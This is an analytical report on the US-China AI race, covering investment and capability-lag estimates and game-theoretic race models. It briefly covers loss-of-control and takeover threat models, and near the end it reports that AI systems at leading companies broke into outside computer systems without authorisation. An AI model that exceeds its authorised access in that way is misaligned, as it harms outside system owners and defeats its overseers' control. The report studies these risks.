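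State money is another reason. Stanford HAI notes that private investment figures probably understate China's total because of the guidance funds. Adding the funds' full average of $16.7 billion a year would raise the Chinese figure for 2025 to about $29 billion and cut the ratio of US to Chinese investment to ten. The private figures probably already include some of the same deals, so this adjustment is likely too large.

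Estimates differ even for Chinese start-up funding. Lee reports that Chinese AI start-ups raised $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 185 per cent on a year earlier. This implies about $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2025, nearly half of Stanford's figure for the whole year. Funding may have slowed later in 2025, but a more likely explanation is that the two sources define AI companies or funding differently.

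Capex totals also miss part of China's spending. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* (2026) notes that state-backed telecoms companies and a wide range of other firms build much of China's AI infrastructure, which makes it harder to track. Aberdeen counted about $67 billion of investment by Chinese technology firms since 2022, barely more than Capital Group's figure for 2025 alone.

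### What it would take to close the gap

Even if the US government spent nothing on AI, the Chinese state would have to spend $673 billion on it in 2026 to make up the difference between US and Chinese hyperscaler capex. That is about 4.6 trillion yuan, more than twice the amount in the reported five-year plan for data centres. It is also twice SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending in 2025 and about eleven times the generous estimate of Chinese state investment in AI.

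Adjusting for PPP reduces the required amount, but it remains implausible. At 3.5 yuan to the dollar, Chinese hyperscalers' capex in 2026 would be worth $229 billion, leaving a gap of $562 billion. The Chinese state would need just under 2 trillion yuan to fill it. Even if chips were as much cheaper in China as labour is, which is unrealistic, the state would have to spend almost the five-year plan's total every year.

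Trivium China makes a similar point about the plan, calling its headline number "peanuts" beside American companies' capex.

### Conclusions that survive a change of definition

American investment is larger when public and private money are combined. Adding a generous estimate of $60 billion in Chinese state investment to $118 billion of Chinese company capex gives $178 billion, less than a quarter of the American companies' $791 billion. Bank of China's planned support for AI would add about $29 billion a year at face value. Including that and converting every yuan at PPP would bring the Chinese total to about $400 billion, roughly half the American one.

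The state also supplies a larger share of combined state and hyperscaler spending in China than in the United States. The Chinese state's share is about 6 per cent on the strict count and about a third on the generous count. The US government's share is less than 5 per cent even on the generous count, so China's is higher whichever count is used for each country.

The claim that China's *government* outspends the US government is less certain. Without guidance funds, the strict count for China falls to $4.6 billion, below the American $6.2 billion. Including data centres puts China well ahead. Data centres are now a large part of AI investment, so the claim is probably true, but anyone making it should say that it covers more than research and military purchases.

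If Congress granted the Pentagon's whole 2027 request for drones and AI infrastructure, and the Pentagon spent the reconciliation money over five years, the generous American count would rise to about $66 billion a year, slightly above the Chinese figure. Most of the increase would go to drones and other autonomous vehicles, so the US would overtake China only if that spending counts as AI investment.

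## How large the lead is, and what models of a race say it buys

The best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months, even though American hyperscalers spent more than seven times as much on capex as Chinese ones in 2025. In models of a technology race, even a short lead can reduce the risk of disaster, by an amount that depends on how long safety work takes and how much each side minds losing.

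### What the 2.7 per cent gap measures

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, gives the best-known figure for the American lead. It puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and concludes that it has "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

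A percentage of such a rating means very little, because only the difference between two ratings matters. If Arena took 1,000 points off every model, the votes would be the same but the gap would become 8.4 per cent. It is more useful to convert the 39 points into an expected share of the votes with the standard chess formula:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

Voters should therefore prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. The same formula gives 51 in 100 for February 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model was 5 points behind.

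Arena measures which answers people like, and both models can presumably answer many of their questions well. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can gain points by adapting a model to the platform. The gap is larger on tests with harder tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested models on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, at 800. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, so a 460-point lead multiplies them by about 13. The 39-point lead on Arena multiplies the odds of winning a vote by 1.25.

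The gap also varied widely across CAISI's tests. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 99. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. No model can get far ahead on a test where its rivals already score close to the maximum, which is one reason why averages over old benchmarks show little difference between the leading models.

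### The lead in months

A lag in months is easier to interpret. It measures how long ago the leaders reached the followers' current level. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. In Epoch AI's comparison, which uses data to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

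Newer estimates mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai make the strongest open models and American companies make the strongest closed ones. Some Chinese models are closed, but they aren't necessarily better than the open ones. In spring 2026 Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index, below the 151.6 of Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6. Epoch found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

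Cyber attacks are a special case because defenders can use the lag to prepare for what open models will soon be able to do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, as models released four months earlier. In company networks simulated by the institute, including one that takes 32 steps to break into and cross (about 20 hours' work for a human expert), GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

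The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that open models may not repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later tests give this warning some support. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, significantly less capable in cyber attacks than the newest leading models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months.

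The table also includes two results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In that assessment, GLM-5.2 performed as well overall as American models released six months earlier, and as well on cyber tasks as American models released four months earlier.

| Followers and what the tests covered | Lag, months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 7 on average | 2023–2025 |
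| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability (CAISI) | 8 | May 2026 |
| Open models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 on average | May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2, general ability (CAISI) | 6 | July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2, cyber (CAISI) | 4 | July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber (UK AISI) | 4–7 | July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3, cyber (Epoch AI) | 6–7 | October 2026 |

Part of the disagreement comes from who picks the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and included some that developers could not have trained on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies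 that may run them badly.

The estimated lag also depends on how the months are counted. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that models appear only every few weeks or months, so a follower rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a little more than GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and a little less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so it was eight months behind GPT-5 or five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. Fitting a trend line avoids having to choose. The average gap of four months that Epoch AI found for open models was also a gap of 8 ECI points. Epoch AI finds that the leading models gain 14 points a year, so 8 points take about seven months.

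The four-month estimate is therefore probably too low for general ability, and six to eight months is more likely. These figures cover only models that outsiders could test. If American developers keep stronger models to themselves for longer than Chinese developers do, the true lead is larger.

### Why so much money buys so short a lead

The United States also has far more computing power than China. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, against 15 per cent for China. Their list covers only a minority of the world's capacity and predates the building boom of 2026, so the five-to-one ratio is rough. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a half-year lead in capability unless computing power and capability are only loosely connected.

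One reason is that much of the computing capacity is used to serve customers, which doesn't make a company's best model more capable. New spending also takes time to have an effect, because servers have to be in place before they can train a model. The enormous American capital spending of 2026 may therefore lengthen the lead in 2027.

Followers also need less computing power to reach a given level, because methods have improved since the leader got there. Epoch's estimates for three models give an idea of the difference:

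| Model | Released | Training computation, 10²⁴ operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the computation, and slightly passed Grok 4 with about an eighty-sixth. Epoch labels the computation figures for the two American models speculative, but even if they are several times too high, Moonshot used much less. The comparison makes Moonshot look more efficient than it was, though, because training computation normally leaves out the experiments before the final run, and a leader needs more of these because nobody has yet shown which ideas work.

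When developers publish their methods, others can use the results of such experiments. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason with a method called GRPO. Developers often train a model by rewarding good answers, and may use a second model, the critic, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO needs no critic, because the model writes several answers to the same question, fixed rules score them, and training favours those that beat the group's average. Removing the critic makes training simpler and cheaper for anyone who adopts the method, including American companies, so publication can help the leader as much as the follower.

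Distillation, a less welcome form of learning, means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower pays for many answers instead of discovering how to produce them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an American allegation that Moonshot did this with Anthropic's models, and suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at cyber attacks than at other tasks. The allegation is unproven, but the explanation is plausible because American companies' safeguards block many requests for help with attacks, which would leave a copier with fewer good examples to learn from.

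American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, so their lower capex partly reflects a shortage of good chips rather than money. If the controls loosened, both the spending gap and the capability gap could shrink. Scarcity also gives Chinese developers a strong reason to make their models cheap to run. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. Across the seven, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. In the British institute's network test, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

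A developer that doubles its spending shouldn't expect to double its lead, because rivals learn part of what it discovers within months. They read about it, copy it from the answers the developer's model gives, or work it out themselves.

### A leader and a runner-up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the standard simple model of what such a lead is worth. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

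The outcome then depends only on the winner's precautions. The AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. The runner-up can overtake only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, with a level just below s − D. It then has two options:

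- Overtake and win. The AI is safe with probability s − D, which is also the runner-up's expected payoff.
- Stay behind. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the runner-up values that result at 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

The runner-up overtakes if s − D is greater than s(1 − e). Subtracting s from both sides and rearranging turns this condition into se > D, or s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses

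s = D/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up would then get 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from overtaking and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from staying behind, so it would gain nothing by lowering its own safety level to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up would get 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.36 from staying behind, so it would overtake.

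A longer lead therefore makes the race safer until the risk reaches zero. Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 removes the risk when enmity is 0.4, but only reduces it from 80 to 60 per cent when enmity is 1. Starting from a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, lowering enmity to 0.4 reduces the risk as much as extending the lead to 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a financial method to the model by having developers agree in advance to share extreme profits. A team that expects a share of the winner's profits if it loses has less reason to take risks to win.

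### What rivals know, and how many there are

The formula above applies when capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They assume each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Since precautions reduce a team's effective capability by at most 1, capability matters more than skipping precautions when µ is large.

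If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is xse/µ. The team also takes on an expected loss of x/n from the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

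If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more precautions. A team with capability c chooses c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Both results hold up when worked through from the assumptions, as does the public case. They give the following risks of disaster:

| Race | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
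| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.4, µ = 2 | 0% | 16% | 19% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.4, µ = 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Cutting corners only slightly improves such a team's chance of winning, whereas two teams that know they are almost level can each expect a small cut in safety to decide the race. In the last row, however, public information is safer than private information. Teams with private information take risks when they know they are weak, and with a low µ even the best team is likely to be weak.

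Extra teams usually add to the danger. In the public case with µ = 2, the average gap between the top two teams is 0.67 when there are two teams and 0.33 when there are five, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

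These percentages are averages over many possible races, so they don't mean that publishing the size of a lead is always harmful. The risk is zero if a leader is known to be ahead by at least e, and the danger comes from learning that a race is close. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, returns to the subject. The effect on the United States and China could depend on which measurement each country's political leaders believe, since a gap of 2.7 per cent suggests a much closer race than a lag of eight months.

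### Converting months into safety

The D in the formula isn't a number of months. It measures the lead in units of what full precautions cost. If going from no precautions to complete ones would delay a project by T months, a lead of L months corresponds to D = L/T, and the leader's safety level becomes

s = L ÷ (e × T), up to a maximum of 1.

The table applies this to two estimates of the US lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months on those CAISI chose. It treats the American developers as one team, although they also race one another.

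| Delay for full precautions | 2-month lead, e = 1 | 2-month lead, e = 0.4 | 8-month lead, e = 1 | 8-month lead, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 months | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 40 months | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. If making an advanced system safe takes eight months of extra work, the present American lead over China may be enough, but if it takes several years, the lead covers only a small part of the time needed. Competition inside the United States makes the problem worse. In March 2026 the top four companies on Arena, all American, were within 25 points of one another, so the leader's margin over its nearest rival is much smaller than the national lead. A national lead provides the safety shown in the table only if the American companies agree not to use it up racing each other, or if one of them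 is well ahead of the rest.

### The assumptions that matter most

The calculation assumes that a developer can make a system safer by taking more time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats this as a central assumption, since it takes racing to mean giving up some safety for a competitive advantage. The assumption is reasonable where testing and security take months. It fails if nobody knows how to make a system safe, because a developer can then wait a year and release something just as dangerous. It also fails if the same work makes a product both safer and better, because T is then close to zero.

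Making an AI system safe may take more computing power rather than more time. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) connects the price of computing with the "safety tax", the extra resources needed to make a system safe. If developers can make a system safe by running more tests on more machines, the American advantage in hardware directly helps them do so, even when the US is only a few months ahead.

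Better safety methods can reduce the risk in a race by less than hoped, because competitors may use the gain in safety to go faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies this response, and a small extension of the Armstrong model illustrates it. In the original model, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 give the leader a safety level of 0.5 and a risk of 50 per cent. The extension adds a new technique that halves the risk at every level of precautions.

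If the leader kept its precautions at 0.5, the risk would fall to 25 per cent. But the runner-up could then overtake with precautions of 0.3 and succeed with probability 0.65, while staying behind would be worth only 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 to it. To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its precautions to 0.2, where even a rival with no precautions can't overtake it. The risk is then 40 per cent, so the technique still helps, but the race cancels three-fifths of its benefit.

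The formula also assumes that the leader knows how far ahead it is. Suppose full precautions take 40 months, enmity is 0.4 and the real lead is eight months. A leader that believes it is only two months ahead chooses a safety level of 0.13 instead of 0.5, which unnecessarily raises the risk from 50 to 88 per cent. A leader that overestimates its lead may lose the race. Both mistakes are easy to make when estimates for a single model range from two to eight months and developers don't reveal everything they have built.

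Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that one win ends the race. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, as if nobody else would finish. In practice, followers have repeatedly matched a leading model within months, and some of those followers have released their models for anyone to download. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the runner-up's is just over 0.3. If both teams finish and their risks are independent, the chance that both systems are safe is about 15 per cent. The runner-up might take more care once it has lost, or the winner's AI might help to contain the second system, but the model covers neither possibility. Unless the winner can use its advantage to make a lasting difference, a seven-month lead delays the danger from followers by about seven months.

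Some later models describe a longer contest. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers reach AI supremacy in some field after a number of rounds, few in a short race and many in a long one. In each round, taking safety precautions lowers a developer's payoff and slows it down. The danger is also different because careless developers bear the risk themselves, so each has a private reason to be careful that it would not have if a disaster hit everyone equally.

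*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines a race in which the winner gains a large prize but a catastrophe would harm everyone. It finds that competitors can go ahead however terrible the catastrophe would be. In a simplified example, a rival is certain to deploy a system that has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of K. A developer that holds back expects to lose 0.1K and also loses the race. If it deploys an equally risky system first, and only the first system matters, it still expects to lose 0.1K but wins the prize. The expected loss is the same either way, so a larger K doesn't give the developer a reason to wait.

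The calculation depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If the rival would stop when the developer stops, holding back avoids the loss of 0.1K, and if K is large enough, both do better by holding back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue along these lines that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each country would need to be able to check that the other had stopped, since a secret project would restore the conditions that favor racing.

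## Whether leading in AI makes catastrophe less likely

Whether a lead in AI makes a catastrophe less likely depends on what the leader does with the time it gains and how its rivals react. In 2026 the leading American companies slowed down by weeks or a few months, often after their own systems had misbehaved. Governments continued to defend the lead mainly as a source of wealth and military power.

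### Four kinds of catastrophe

People who say that leading makes the world safer may have any of four dangers in mind:

- Loss of control: AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people can no longer stop them.
- Misuse by third parties: a terrorist group or criminal gang uses AI to make a biological weapon or shut down power grids.
- War between great powers: AI gives one side a reason to attack, or a faulty system starts a fight that neither side wanted.
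- Permanent concentration of power: a government, company or single person uses AI to gain power that nobody else can take away.

A lead can allow extra months of testing, which reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but a rival that sees the leader pulling away may become more willing to fight. A secure American lead would make a Chinese world dictatorship less likely, but it would not remove the risk of an American one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned about one person or company gaining too much power, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, and that could happen in any country.

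### The case for leading

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for leading in AI in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He expected AI to match skilled workers by about 2027 and then take over AI research, which would produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within about another year. He argued that whoever had it first would gain a decisive military advantage. Kannegieter (2024), in a critical review for the website Lawfare, quotes his claim that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Aschenbrenner feared that if China developed superintelligence first, it might set up a totalitarian world regime that nobody could overthrow.

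He argues that with a lead of a month or two, the United States would have to keep going through the most dangerous period. A lead of one or two years would give it "at least a reasonable margin to get safety right", because it could slow down at the critical moment without losing. The present lead of six to eight months falls between the two.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a related strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries until it had a clear advantage, even if temporary. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that joined. Eventually, its adversaries would find joining more attractive than competing. This is mainly an argument about war and concentration of power. The strategy depends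 on adversaries accepting the offer before they feel desperate enough to fight.

By September 2026, Amodei was describing the lead in AI as time that democracies could use to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Democracies could slow down by no more than their lead over China, so he wanted that lead to be as large as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. If so, leading makes catastrophe less likely only if the leader is more careful than whoever would replace it.

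The US government gives different reasons for wanting to lead in AI. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, his former AI adviser, as saying that the US is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". The government's AI plan of July 2025, called "Winning the Race", prioritizes faster innovation, energy and infrastructure, and secure supply chains, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026).

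Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to a safety argument in November 2026, when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyber attacks, according to the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026). This argument about misuse works if hospitals and power companies can use the better American models to repair their systems before attackers have equally good Chinese models.

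China's government also wants to lead. Its 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its new five-year plan gives AI a central role in upgrading industry. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development.

Beijing presents American attempts to keep a lead in AI as part of the problem. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the state newspaper *Global Times* described his proposal as an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The criticism has some basis, since Amodei's plan includes keeping China behind. But China aims to be first in AI by 2030, so it also has an interest in objecting to an American lead.

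### Pulling the rival along

A developer that advances faster may also speed up the rivals following it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese developers copy American models' answers and methods, and may also benefit from smuggled chips or stolen secrets.

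Anthropic hopes to lead its competitors towards better safety practices. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that to do this it also races towards superintelligence, which prompts other frontier companies to race as well.

The best reply is that a lead doesn't have to come from speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage lies mainly in having about nine times as much computing power as China. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might allow research to go 1.9 times as fast when AI does much of the work. A Chinese laboratory working alone at that slower pace would need about a year to make up a lead of six and a half months, even if the American one stopped completely:

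6.5 months × 1.9 = 12.4 months

In practice it might take less time, because the Chinese laboratory could keep learning from American models already on sale. The computing ratio is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours puts it at about 16 to one, while the 2025 supercomputer survey implied five to one.

When a leader slows down, followers that depend on it slow down too. ChinaTalk points out that if copying saves China about six months, and American companies hold their models back for six extra months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. This works only if outsiders can't get access to the models in the meantime. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or the methods behind them. He cites a 2024 RAND study which found that the leading laboratories were not on track to keep out a determined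 state.

The objection is therefore stronger against developing AI faster than against having a lead. If much of the lead comes from chips, the United States could keep most of it while developing more slowly, and would strengthen its position more by guarding its models than by releasing the next one a month earlier.

### Provoking an attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a state that expected to lose the AI race might respond by spying on the leading project, damaging its training runs through cyber attacks or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. They expected this threat to deter any state from trying to dominate through AI, and called such deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

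Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government trailing in AI counts the leader's permanent victory as a loss of 100. Sabotage would halve the leader's chance of winning but bring a loss of 20, including the danger of retaliation. If the leader's chance is 30 per cent, sabotage cuts the expected loss from its victory by 15, too little to justify it. If a growing lead raises the chance to 60 per cent, sabotage cuts that loss by 30 and becomes worthwhile. But if the leader could convince the trailing government that defeat would be a loss of only 30, sabotage would never cut the expected loss by more than 15, so it wouldn't be worthwhile however large the lead became.

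There are two good replies. Sabotage may be harder than the theory requires, because companies can move work between data centres and keep copies of a model, and outsiders may not know which project is close to success. The leader can also prepare. JPMorganChase describes "rideout", a strategy from RAND's researchers that aims to make an attack on American AI projects less likely and to limit the harm if an adversary gains a military advantage first.

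Neither reply shows that a long lead is harmless. If sabotage is difficult, a frightened rival might choose a larger attack. China has little reason to despair now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The danger would increase if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that some supporters of a US lead want, and Beijing saw no acceptable future in second place.

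### A race nobody can win

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), arguing that the belief that motivates a race to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. States would race because they expect superintelligence to give the winner a decisive military advantage. But if it is that powerful, a rival has good reason to go to war to stop it from being built, the builder may lose control of it, and whoever does control it could overturn a democracy from within. They conclude that the main problem between the United States and China is a lack of trust, since both would prefer that nobody built it.

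Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks a similar question about Amodei's position: if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, why assume that the United States would still control it? Bauschard still accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, and that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

The usual argument for seeking a lead is that a rival may build superintelligence anyway, and if it won't stop, the choice is between building it first and letting the rival do so. Even some supporters of a pause accept this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research and negotiate with China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. A lead would then be a useful fallback,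 but it would be a mistake to rely on it before trying to negotiate.

A country can also lead in AI without racing to superintelligence, for example by using today's AI to repair software or detect disease outbreaks. Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to the part of the spending that companies justify by expecting AI to improve itself, not to these uses.

### A race only one side is running

The two countries may not be competing for the same thing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, finds little evidence that China's government is racing towards superintelligence in the way American leaders describe, and warns that talk of such a race can start one. In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), Deogin similarly criticizes *Situational Awareness*, arguing that presenting AI as a contest for national survival makes that contest more likely.

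China's investment gives this view some support. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes Chinese policy as a bet on using AI throughout the economy, while the United States bets on the most advanced models. In 2024 Chinese factories had about 2 million robots in operation, five times as many as American factories had. But China has not necessarily spread AI faster. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26 per cent in the United States.

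Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many signs of a Chinese advantage are misleading. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its industry uses almost two-thirds of that, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

These facts weaken the claim that China is about to win the AI race, but its AI could still be dangerous. Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months whether or not Beijing wants superintelligence, and Beijing could change its goals faster than it could build a chip industry. It is reasonable to prepare for competition with China, but not to skip safety work on the grounds that China is about to win.

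### How companies used their lead in 2026

A version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped the company's promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This supports the view that leaders can be more cautious than companies in a close race. It doesn't prove that Anthropic would pause if it had such a lead, and under this policy a reckless competitor could end a pause by catching up.

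One company does appear to have given up part of its lead to delay a release. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The delay kept a model with unusual hacking ability away from most users for four months, but it could not restrict rivals' models. Open models catch up in their ability to carry out cyber attacks after about four to seven months, so a much longer delay would have added less and less protection for the public.

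In the summer of 2026, AI systems at leading companies broke into outside computer systems without authorisation. This shows that being ahead doesn't make a developer safe, though a different leader might not have done better. The economic damage was small, so the companies got a warning before their systems could cause a catastrophe. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

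Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. These delays show that a company can stop during intense competition. But incidents made OpenAI stop, so the delays are poor evidence that companies use a comfortable lead to slow down voluntarily.

Anthropic's later delay is a better test, because the company says no incident caused it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that new products kept appearing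 on schedule. But Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so some delay probably took place.

The company also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate and suggests imagining six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. On that assumption, the promise would delay that point by at most 12 weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry would delay it by 12 to 18 months, within the range of the extra year or two he asked for in September. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

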